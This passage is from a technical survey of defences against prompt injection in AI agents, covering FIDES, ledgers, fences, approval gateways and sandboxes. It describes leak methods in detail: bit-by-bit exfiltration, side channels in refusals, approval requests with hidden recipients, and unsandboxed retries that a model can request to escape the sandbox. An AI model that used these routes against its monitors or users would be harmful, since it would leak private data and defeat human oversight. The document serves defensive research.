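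An attacker can succeed by controlling a single bit. In another FIDES example, a user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above four. A hostile review that changes the answer from no to yes causes the agent to book the hotel, even though the label correctly records that only one bit of untrusted information was involved.

Several yes-or-no answers can together leak a whole secret. Identifying one of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes takes fourteen answers, because thirteen can distinguish only 2¹³ = 8,192 possibilities, while fourteen can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384. If the reset code has four digits and the planner asks fourteen questions about a batch of emails that includes both the code and a hostile message, the message could make the quarantined model ignore the questions and answer with the binary digits of the code. If the agent then acts in a way that reveals each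 answer to the attacker, the attacker can reconstruct the code.

The FIDES label wouldn't reveal the problem. Combining two data types gives the smallest type that covers both, so the label is the same after fourteen yes-or-no answers as after one. A policy that relies on small outputs therefore also needs a running total of the answers.

*L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend themselves, keeps such a total in a ledger. The ledger charges for secret information when the agent reads it, because after the model has processed the data nobody can tell which parts of an output came from it. An agent can't reveal more about a secret than it has taken in:

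*I*(secret; output) ≤ *I*(secret; state) ≤ amount of the secret read

Here *I* is the information that one thing gives about another, and the state is everything the agent currently holds. An agent that has read 64 bytes of private data and sends two 50-byte messages can have leaked at most 64 bytes, even though the messages total 100. For the fourteen questions, the ledger would count one bit per answer, and a ten-bit limit would stop the planner before it had received enough to identify the code.

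### What the AgentDojo tests measured

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES with its policy checks switched off carried out 21, because nothing stopped the planner from reading a variable that contained hostile content and continuing. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

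That zero comes after a manual review, in which Costa and colleagues excluded three attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes against FIDES. Across all the agents, they excluded three kinds of cases: attacks that AgentDojo counted although the policy had blocked the call, actions the policy allowed because they leaked nothing, and injections that only changed what the agent told its user, such as praise for a particular destination. The exclusions are reasonable for a system that controls tool calls, but a user who acts on the false praise can still be harmed.

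Protected agents completed considerably fewer tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with o1 when there was no attack. The last row is a simple average of the four environments.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
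| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Average | 84 | 44 | 61 |

Hiding data in variables recovers much of the performance lost to policy checks, and it helps more with a stronger planner. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES averaged only 50%. Even with o1, the loss was about 23 percentage points, though Costa and colleagues describe it as modest. Their smaller figure of 6.3% comes from runs without policy checks. Some of the failures are intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy exists to prevent.

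Two features of the tests limit what we can conclude from the absence of successful attacks. First, AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Every field that an attack used was therefore labeled correctly in advance, and the tests show only how FIDES performs with good labels. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from.

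The tested policies were also weaker than the formal ones. For trusted action, the software checked the call's label but not the labels of its arguments. An email had to satisfy only this check or a version of permitted flow. In the earlier example, an attacker replaced Bob's address in the meeting notes. The planner can pass that address to `email.write` in a variable without reading it. Because the call carries a trusted label, the tested policy would allow it and Bob's document would go to the attacker. The formal version of trusted action would block the email because the address is untrusted.

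The tests also left out the software that forces the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form, because few AgentDojo tasks needed it, so they provide no evidence about how well policies based on small outputs work.

Microsoft has since released FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

### Planning around the policy

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, think comparisons based on task completion make such systems look worse than they are. Coding assistants and similar products commonly ask a person to approve every consequential action. In earlier tests, the protected agents had to finish tasks without any approvals, while the ordinary agent ran as if someone had approved everything.

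Instead, they count the approvals a person would have to give across all the tasks an agent completes, and measure the share of tasks it completes with no more than *k* approvals each. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asks before each consequential call needed 48.2 approvals on average over repeated runs of the benchmark. Adding labels, and asking only when a call failed its policy, reduced this to 32.4 with the same completion rate. FIDES needed 18.8.

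PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES whose planner is given the policies and the label of its own conversation. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. This discourages it from needlessly opening untrusted text and losing the ability to act. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals where FIDES needed 36.8, but it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

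PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving up to ten separate calls. But a user who overlooks an injected instruction in the email also authorises the attack, and won't see a separate request to approve the malicious call. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user will stop calls caused by an injection, so their results don't measure this risk. They chose not to offer a similar shortcut for making private data public, because whether that is appropriate depends too much on the particular message.

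PRUDENTIA stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, and needed no approvals. The user's tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, and the agent could do both without reading anything a stranger had written.

### Explicit secrecy and what it leaves out

Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take two versions of the agent's stored data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, which look identical to an outsider and differ only in their secrets. Let *g* be the effect on the stored data of one particular sequence of steps. Explicit secrecy requires that

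if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂),

where =ₗ means that an outsider can't see any difference. As long as the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets doesn't change anything the outsider can see.

The condition fixes the steps, but an agent chooses its steps after reading the data. Suppose it has two tools that take no arguments, one that loads a public news page and one that loads the weather. After reading the user's calendar, the model could load the news if the user has a job interview today and the weather if not. Neither request contains anything private, and permitted flow has no argument to check, but someone who can see which page the agent loads learns about the interview. The order of calls can also carry information, and so can their number, as in the loop that Tallam and Miller described for CaMeL. The proof does not cover timing or the size of network messages.

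A stronger property, noninterference, would also prevent secrets from affecting which steps the agent takes. Costa and colleagues reject it as impractical because the agent could make almost no outwardly visible call after reading anything secret. The schedule assistant, for example, could not email anyone after reading the calendar. Explicit secrecy is a common compromise in other software, including systems that track private data on phones. The gap between the two properties may be wider for agents, because a model can respond to anything it has read and nobody can inspect its code to find the relevant branch.

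### Information in a refusal

Refusals can also reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an injected agent that tries to read a protected password file. The monitor refuses, and the agent receives no data. But if the error is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", it reveals that the file exists. The agent can then email that fact to the attacker without including anything from the file, and no label covers the fact because no tool returned it.

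One refusal usually reveals little. An attacker could learn more by having the agent try a long list of files and report which attempts failed, or could hide the result by passing it through a harmless tool such as a calculator. The permitted-flow policy can also leak information, because its decisions depend on labels that may be private. If FIDES refuses to send the boss a schedule because he isn't invited to one of the meetings, the refusal reveals that such a meeting exists.

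Chinaei's remedy, a monitor called ARM, records each refusal in a graph of the agent's calls and data. It links the refusal to the next call and blocks that call, because the refusal may have influenced it. FIDES reports a refusal to its planner so that the planner can try something else, and ARM would block that attempt even if it were harmless. Taken literally, the published algorithm would also block every later call, because each blocked call is a new refusal linked to the next call. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule will cause false alarms and can miss leaks that take several steps.

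The evidence for ARM is thin. Chinaei tested it on three hand-written attacks without a language model, and compared it with a deliberately simple monitor that didn't follow data through more than one tool. FIDES already follows data through multiple tools, so only the attack based on a refusal bears on it. Even that test is less convincing than it seems, because the monitor refused to open the password file only because its name was on a forbidden list. It would have refused even if the file didn't exist, so the agent's message that the file exists would have been a guess.

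The problem remains when a refusal depends on secret data. Returning the same error for a forbidden file and a missing one would remove the clue in Chinaei's main example without blocking later calls. It wouldn't help in the example of the boss's schedule, because there the secret determines whether the refusal happens.

### Comparing the call with the request

Labels can show that untrusted text may have influenced a call, but not whether the user wanted the call anyway. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for both. It draws a graph of the data that led to each call. If a path runs from an untrusted or secret source to a dangerous effect, it looks for the least disruptive link to cut, which often means blocking the call. Separately, it lists the effects the call would have and checks them against permissions derived from the user's request alone, much as ToolFence does.

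Li, Wang and colleagues prove that cutting the graph separates the source from the effect, provided the graph includes every relevant flow. But they tested a different configuration, in which a call blocked by the path check can still run if the user's request covers its effects. Allowing such a call restores the path, so the proof doesn't apply to their results.

The results do show why they made this choice. In a sample of AgentDojo cases, an undefended agent using a Qwen model completed 76.8% of its tasks, and 37.4% of attacks succeeded. The path check and the request check each stopped every attack when used alone, but the agent completed only 13.6% of its tasks with the path check, compared with 64.6% with the request check. On AgentDyn, another benchmark, the path check again stopped every attack, but the agent completed no legitimate tasks. Blocking everything that untrusted data may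 have influenced therefore does not by itself produce a useful agent. FIDES reduces that influence by hiding text from the planner, while PACE makes exceptions for calls that match the request.

Across eight benchmarks and three models, the tested version of PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. In the worst group of AgentDojo attacks, 8.1% still succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, down from 100% without a defence. Li, Wang and colleagues do not claim noninterference and acknowledge that an attacker can still learn from refusals.

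In their tests of rival systems, up to 40.5% of attacks on FIDES succeeded on WASP with the Qwen model, and FIDES completed none of the user's tasks. Kolluri and colleagues, however, report that FIDES performs about as well on WASP as PRUDENTIA, which stopped every attack. The two teams used different models, but the policy checks don't depend on the model, so the results probably differ because the teams set up the labels or policies differently.

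### Labels, declarations and propagation

Someone has to assign the labels correctly. On WASP, Kolluri and colleagues marked posts and issue descriptions as untrusted but buttons and other page elements as trusted, which is safe only if no stranger can control the text of a button. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although the sender may have shared the contents more widely. They also mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted if a prompt-injection detector finds nothing in it. The detector would then be part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who fooled it would get past trusted action as well.

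Tools have to declare accurately what they read and write. If the calendar tool also fetches notes from a shared document but its declaration omits them, a stranger's note can enter the conversation with a trusted label. For tools that have no declaration, *APPA* (2026) keeps a list of sources whose labels are still unknown. It allows a call only if the call would be permitted whatever those labels turned out to be. This is safer than assuming that a tool without a declaration is harmless, but it doesn't help when a declaration exists and is wrong.

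The code that combines labels must cover every way one value can affect another, including through storage that the agent reads in a later session. CaMeL's interpreter did not cover them all, so it could leave a trusted label on an address chosen partly based on an email.

Costa and colleagues also trust the model, while *APPA* leaves it outside the trusted computing base. The permitted-flow check works whatever the model's goals, as long as the labels are correct. But the trusted-action check requires trusting the model, because a trusted label shows only that the planner has read nothing untrusted, not that it is serving its user.

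## Withdrawing tools and asking for approval

Labels work only if somebody has classified every data source and specified who may read its data. A cruder rule needs only a list of the sources that outsiders can write to. Once the agent reads from any of them, it loses every tool that could do harm. The two-state monitor for the schedule assistant was a milder version. It restricted email after the agent had read the calendar, whereas the full rule would remove the email tool.

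### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Many developers know the idea of withdrawing tools from rules of thumb such as Willison's (2025). *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read a hostile message, look up the user's data and send it to the attacker. The data can also leave through a web request, or through the links and images Willison warned about in 2023. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

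Users can create this combination without noticing, because MCP encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also create it. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories and publish proposed changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers damage as well as theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

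- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that can delete the user's files but can't communicate with anyone satisfies Willison's rule, yet an injection could make it delete them. Deletion falls under [C] in Meta's rule. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check.

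The schedule assistant has all three. Following Meta's advice for a similar email assistant, its designer could let it read only calendar entries from people the user trusts. Alternatively, the designer could let it send email only if the recipient is trusted or the user has checked the draft. Removing its access to private data would not work, because it needs that access to read the schedule it sends.

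Meta also lets an agent swap one property for another during a session. For example, it can browse the web without access to private data, then permanently disable communication and access internal systems.

Meta's Rule of Two addresses only prompt injection. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes a company's production systems with little human intervention, while filters keep out text from unknown authors. The rule offers no protection if the agent's model makes a serious mistake or works against its user. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that need other defences.

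### Comparison with an agent that ignores injections

Neither rule defines what it means for an agent to be secure. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proposes a definition and proves when withdrawing tools satisfies it. The framework, PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), applies to agents whose trusted planner fixes the steps before the model reads any untrusted text.

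Noninterference would be too strict here as well. If Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, sending it violates noninterference even though she allowed it. Obeying an injection also doesn't always make the assistant insecure. If a hostile email says "send your calendar" and the assistant complies, the attacker learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed. But if the email gets the assistant to include a password-reset code, the attacker learns something no meeting request would have revealed.

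Dongol therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be two runs of an agent with secrets σ₁ and σ₂. The runs leak this pair of secrets if

Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂),

where Act is the text that the attacker supplies and Obs is what the attacker observes. In words, the attacker sends the same text both times and can tell the two secrets apart from what comes back. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, starting with the same memory, can also leak every pair of secrets that the real agent leaks.

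The attacker may send the reference agent a different text, so Alice's assistant passes when the injection asks for her calendar. A genuine meeting request would make the reference agent reveal it too. The assistant fails when the injection asks for the reset code, because no email makes the reference agent send that.

This flexibility creates a loophole. Suppose a task lets an outsider guess a PIN and learn whether the guess is right. For any two PINs, some guess tells them apart, so the definition allows an injection that makes the agent send the whole PIN. Dongol identifies this loophole and closes it with a stricter definition, uniform relative security. The results on withdrawing tools also hold under this definition.

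### Early, middle and late fences

Dongol calls the withdrawal of tools a fence. In the main example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, and the run goes as follows:

1. The agent looks up Alice's private account number.
2. It reads the email, which contains an instruction to load a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the web address.
3. The model obeys and requests the page.
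4. The monitor allows the request, and the attacker's server receives the number.

This agent is not relatively secure, because it loads a page and the reference agent never does. In the fenced version, the monitor withdraws the web tool at step 2 and refuses the request at step 3. Alice still gets her summary because the plan never needed the web. The original agent would also be relatively secure with only the inbox or only the web tool. It leaks because it has both, much as Willison's rule would predict.

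The plan can also raise the fence itself by calling a function named `Lock`, which disables the tool for sending messages for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for this call:

| Version | When the plan calls `Lock` | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | After reading the email and then a secret | The secret |
| Middle fence | After reading the email but before reading the secret | Private data the agent already held |
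| Early fence | Before reading the email | Nothing |

The middle fence can still allow a leak. The agent can no longer send anything by the time it reads the secret, but it may have started with private data in memory, perhaps from an earlier session, and the model can send that data between reading the email and calling `Lock`.

Meta's design for an agent that switches from web browsing to internal systems also withdraws tools partway through the task. This is safe only if the agent holds nothing private while it browses. Meta's browsing example limits private information only "beyond the initial prompt", so anything confidential in the user's request could still leak.

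### The fence theorem

Let *R* be the set of tools that the monitor withdraws when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol proves that the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan and whatever the attacker writes, under these conditions:

- *R* contains every tool that an injection can make the model call.
- No later input from a trusted source gives back a tool in *R*.
- Each injection causes a single tool call.
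- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, although the arguments of a call may include any secret the agent holds.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.
- The run ends.

The theorem extends to agents that run indefinitely if the model can't keep following injected instructions forever. Such agents usually need their tools back eventually, and the monitor may restore them only after a fresh session has cleared the untrusted text from the model's context. Dongol gives the example of an agent that posts a daily report to Alice's own workspace and then reads an email. If each new report restores the tool for sending messages while the previous email is still in context, that email can make the model send the new report to the attacker.

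The single-call condition matters because an injected program could do harm without calling any tool. If the plan is to read an email and send it back to its sender, an injected program could replace the stored email with a secret. The plan would then send the secret, and the fence would not stop it because the plan needs to send that message. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for injected programs, but it requires a sandbox that discards their changes and a fence that covers reading as well as calling tools.

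The proof relies on the monitor refusing every injected call after the first untrusted read. These refusals have no effect that the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait during them and then continue in step with the real one. Dongol produced the proofs with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code, which matters little because Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified each one. Isabelle can't check whether the definitions accurately describe a real agent.

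### Seven assumptions about the deployment

A company that wants to rely on these results has to build a system that meets seven assumptions:

1. Trusted software runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change its steps.
2. The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor, which decides one request at a time.
3. Untrusted text enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read, so the fence is in place before the text arrives.
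4. A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
5. The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. For example, showing Alice a summary must not load an image from the attacker's server.
6. A fresh session erases everything the model retains from untrusted text, including anything it has stored outside the visible conversation.
7. Attackers can't write to the sources that the plan treats as trusted.

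A program that checks every call and read before carrying it out, as AgentDojo's does, satisfies the two assumptions about mediation, but an agent with an unmonitored browser doesn't. For the schedule assistant, the last assumption is the easiest to get wrong. Dongol specifically excludes calendars that accept invitations from outsiders, even though the calendar belongs to the user and may feel like a trusted source.

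The framework also excludes tools whose output depends on the agent's query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. This limits it considerably, because many agents use such tools in most of their tasks.

### The cost of losing a tool

A fence on the schedule assistant would stop it from sending the reset code anywhere in response to the hostile invitation. It would also stop the assistant from emailing the schedule to the boss, which the task requires it to do after reading the calendar. The same problem arises in any task where the agent has to reply to what it has read.

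Relative security doesn't detect this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't send the schedule either. A monitor that refuses every call passes the test, and Dongol says designers must check separately whether the agent completes its tasks. Dongol reports proofs about 25 small agents but no completion rates.

In an attack involving GitHub's MCP server, reported in 2025, a hostile issue made an agent publish private data in a pull request, a public proposal to change some code. Dongol's model of the attack shows that a fence would have blocked the pull request. But the user had asked the agent to deal with the open issues, and the fence would also have blocked any legitimate pull request this might have required.

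Splitting a tool into narrower ones can let the agent keep more of its abilities when tools are withdrawn. In another of Dongol's examples, a mail server provides a separate sending tool for each recipient, and the fence withdraws all of them except the one for the person Alice wants to write to. The schedule assistant could similarly keep a tool that can only email the boss. The theorem would not cover injections that use this tool, so the invitation could still make the model send the boss something private.

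Removing a tool can also change a verdict from secure to insecure. Suppose a plan deliberately emails some private data to the attacker, and an injection makes the model send the same data through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the injection reveals nothing extra. If the designer removes the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals the data, so the web request counts as a leak, which is how the definition is meant to work.

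Dongol's proofs concern only leaks, so they don't cover an injection that deletes Alice's files without revealing anything. A fence that includes the deletion tool would still block that injection. The fence also offers some protection against a model working against its user. If such a model searched the mailbox for the reset code, it would lose its email tool, because the mailbox contains text from outsiders. But before it first read anything untrusted, it could send out any private data it already held.

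### Approving a tool or an exact call

Human approval lets an agent use a tool after reading untrusted text. Whether this is safe depends on exactly what the person approves.

Dongol describes an agent that handles Alice's email in a loop. In each round, it reads an email, takes a reply that Alice has approved and sends it. The agent also holds private data that its plan never sends. In the first version, Alice's approval allows the next use of the message-sending tool, whatever its arguments. An attacker writes "send the private data", and the model follows this instruction after Alice has approved her reply but before the plan sends it. The monitor lets the private data go to the attacker because the approval is still unused, then blocks Alice's reply because the approval has been used up.

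A limit on the number of messages fails in the same way. If the assistant may send one message per run, an injection can use that message to send the reset code, and the planned reply never goes out. The limit works if the assistant sends its one planned message before reading anything untrusted.

In the second version, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call. The monitor refuses the message with the private data because it doesn't match what she approved. Dongol proves that, as long as the model can't obey injections forever, the attacker sees only the approved replies, in order, whatever message an injection tries to send. Unlike a fence, this version still delivers Alice's replies.

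Timing still leaks a little information. If the private data is identical to Alice's approved reply, the monitor allows the injected message, which goes out one step before the plan would have sent it. An attacker who can measure this timing learns whether the data matches the reply. This reveals very little about most private data, but it could matter if the secret had only a few possible values and the attacker could influence many of Alice's replies.

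### The software that presents the request

The proof treats Alice's approval as a trusted input, so it assumes that she knows what she is approving and that nobody else can approve on her behalf. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval and the approval applies to exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already require something similar for remote payments, where the authorisation code is valid only for the amount and payee shown to the customer.

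Many agents fail the first condition because they ask for approval in a chat where the agent, or someone impersonating the user, can also write. Others send the request to the user's phone but let the agent write the description of the action. Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds the attacker's address as a hidden recipient and leaves this out of its description. They showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description but refused it when trusted software listed the actual recipients.

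Their reference system, Agent Step-Up, puts a gateway between the agent and its tools:

1. The gateway converts the requested call into a standard record of its effects and stores it.
2. It writes the approval request from this record and puts any explanation from the agent in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a digest of the record.
4. The gateway runs the stored record and nothing else.

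Across the full set of tests, the 15 models caught 30% of attacks when they relied on the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's version. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Moving the approval to a separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the agent's own machine. The study had no human participants, so the percentages don't measure how often people would catch the same attacks. In practice, ordinary software should write the approval request, because the agent's account may be false.

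Existing products often fall short of this. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents and their tools. In four of the eight runtimes they could test for this flaw, an action could change after the user approved it. None of the seven they could test for flooding limited the number of approval requests during a run. Agent Step-Up does limit requests, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated person.

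### How carefully people check

The best measurement of human attention to approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

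Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because they were working in a test environment where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify relying on approval as a security boundary, and it casts doubt on the assumption by Kolluri and colleagues that users will stop every call caused by an injection.

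Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of inattention because most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the risk evidently isn't enough to prevent it. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their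 own behaviour and didn't aim for a representative sample, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate their carelessness.

Approval prompts can be uninformative or too frequent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. It examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Some users turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session.

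Others tell the agent not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic found that nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a product that treats them as a lasting preference could make permanent a permission the user gave out of impatience.

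Asking users to write rules in advance may not help either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked fewer excessive actions than case-by-case approval or review by a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that took place.

Approving a whole plan interrupts the user less often and gives them something more meaningful to read, but the plan can't show values that the agent will discover later. The schedule assistant's user could approve "read today's calendar and email it to my boss" before the agent starts, but not the exact message, which hasn't been written yet. Dongol's result about exact calls would require a second approval once the message is ready. If the hostile invitation has added a false meeting, the approval prompt will display it accurately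 among the genuine ones, and the user will still have to notice it.

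## Confining execution, network access and credentials

A user who sees `python3 setup.py` in an approval prompt can't tell much about what the file will do, and neither can a monitor that checks only the command's text. A coding agent may have written the file a minute earlier.

Confinement doesn't require anyone to predict what a command will do. It limits what the running program can reach.

### What a command line hides

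Jing's attacks showed how a command can disguise the name of a protected file, but an undisguised name can also mislead. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of `exports/latest`, a symbolic link inside a project folder that redirects to a private payroll file, which a check on the name would not detect.

Even one well-known program can be too flexible to check from its arguments. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents and uses Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, as a case study. Git's options, configuration files and hooks (scripts that it runs automatically) can start other programs or change where data goes. A model that may supply any arguments can therefore indirectly choose what code runs or where data goes, even if a wrapper blocks the obvious options. Agent libOS replaces the command line with a fixed set of Git operations,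 much like Jing's structured records. But if the agent also has permission to run an interpreter such as Python, a script can call Git directly with the user's full authority, which only a lower layer can prevent.

### Files, network routes and system calls

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is a useful case because Anthropic documents its gaps as well as its restrictions. The documentation describes the design but doesn't report how many attacks the sandbox stops. The sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, the operating system restricts each shell command and every process the command starts, using bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

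The first layer controls access to files. On Linux, a sandbox can give a command its own view of the file system, with some directories writable, some read-only and some missing. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They can read almost everything on the computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user blocks them. Even inside the project, the sandbox denies writes to Claude Code's settings, Git hooks and shell startup files, because a command that edited these could make its own code run outside the sandbox later.

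The second layer controls the network. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network environment with no direct connection to the outside. It can reach allowed sites only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards its requests. Programs that don't use the proxy can't connect even to an allowed site, so this part fails closed. The list of allowed sites starts empty, and the user normally decides whether to add each new one.

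The sandbox's network and file limits depend on each other. Without the network limits, a command could read the user's login keys and send them out over the network. Without the file limits, it could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use that program's network access.

A third layer filters system calls. On Linux, an optional filter blocks Unix sockets, which a command can use to send requests to other programs on the same machine. A program outside the sandbox may have permissions that the command lacks and use them to carry out the request. For example, a command that can access the socket of Docker, a program that runs software in containers, effectively controls the whole machine.

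All three layers rely on the kernel, which the sandboxed command shares with everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw could let the command escape. Anthropic's deployment guide describes two stronger options. gVisor handles most system calls itself, so hostile code would have to exploit gVisor before it could attack the real kernel. A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, but security then depends on the software that runs the virtual machine. Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds, so slow startup is a weak reason to avoid them.

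### Tools and commands outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. The file and web tools follow separate permission rules, so blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file may not stop the file-reading tool from doing so, and the sandbox's list of allowed sites doesn't restrict the tool that fetches web pages. The sandbox alone therefore doesn't provide complete mediation, and Anthropic says it isn't sufficient for unattended work. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine puts all of these components behind the same boundary.

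When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may also request a retry outside it, without restrictions. In the ordinary manual mode, the user must approve the retry, while in automatic mode a classifier model decides. But a rule that already allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt. Anthropic's own figures showed that many Claude Code users have rules allowing any Python command, which makes the sandbox effectively optional for Python code. This may be tolerable if the model is only trying to finish its work, but a misled or worst-case model could get its code out of the sandbox just by requesting it.

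An administrator can switch off these retries. A second setting makes Claude Code refuse to start if the sandbox is unavailable. Without it, commands run unconfined if a required software package is missing. Both settings seem necessary if a company wants to treat the sandbox as a boundary.

Letting one command run outside the sandbox can give an agent more access than the user expects. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a user might exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file. Claude Code can then edit that file and run the command with the user's full access. A coding agent also has to write code, and the sandbox doesn't limit what that code does if somebody later runs it outside.

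### An approved destination and a secret in the message

A sandbox without network access stops leaks, but it also stops legitimate uploads. Designers often solve this with a host mediator, a program outside the sandbox that makes approved requests for the agent. Claude Code's proxy partly fills this role, and Khan's combination of a kernel rule and SoundGate works on the same principle.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested what happens when the same approved service can receive both useful work and a secret. In the typical case, a coding agent has to upload a status report. Hostile text in the project tells it to send the contents of a secret configuration file to the same service. Singh and Srinivasa compared five configurations:

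- B0 had neither a check on calls nor a strict sandbox.
- B1 checked each proposed call against rules. For uploads, the rules considered only the destination.
- B2 used a strict sandbox with no network access and read-only protected files.
- B3 combined the two, and a mediator outside the sandbox delivered the uploads that the check approved.
- B4 added a check to B3 that refused an upload if it contained a complete line from the secret file.

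In the first study, Singh and Srinivasa ran seven attack tasks and four ordinary ones twice in each configuration, for a total of 110 runs. The second study had 18 attack tasks and 12 ordinary ones, for 300 runs. They planted a new fake secret for each run and looked for it in what the test servers received, instead of relying on the defences' own logs. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached a server, a protected file changed or the agent contacted an unauthorised server.

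| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first study | Ordinary tasks completed, first study | Harmful attack runs, second study | Ordinary tasks completed, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0: neither control | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| B1: call check | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| B2: strict sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| B3: both, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
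| B4: mediator with line check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

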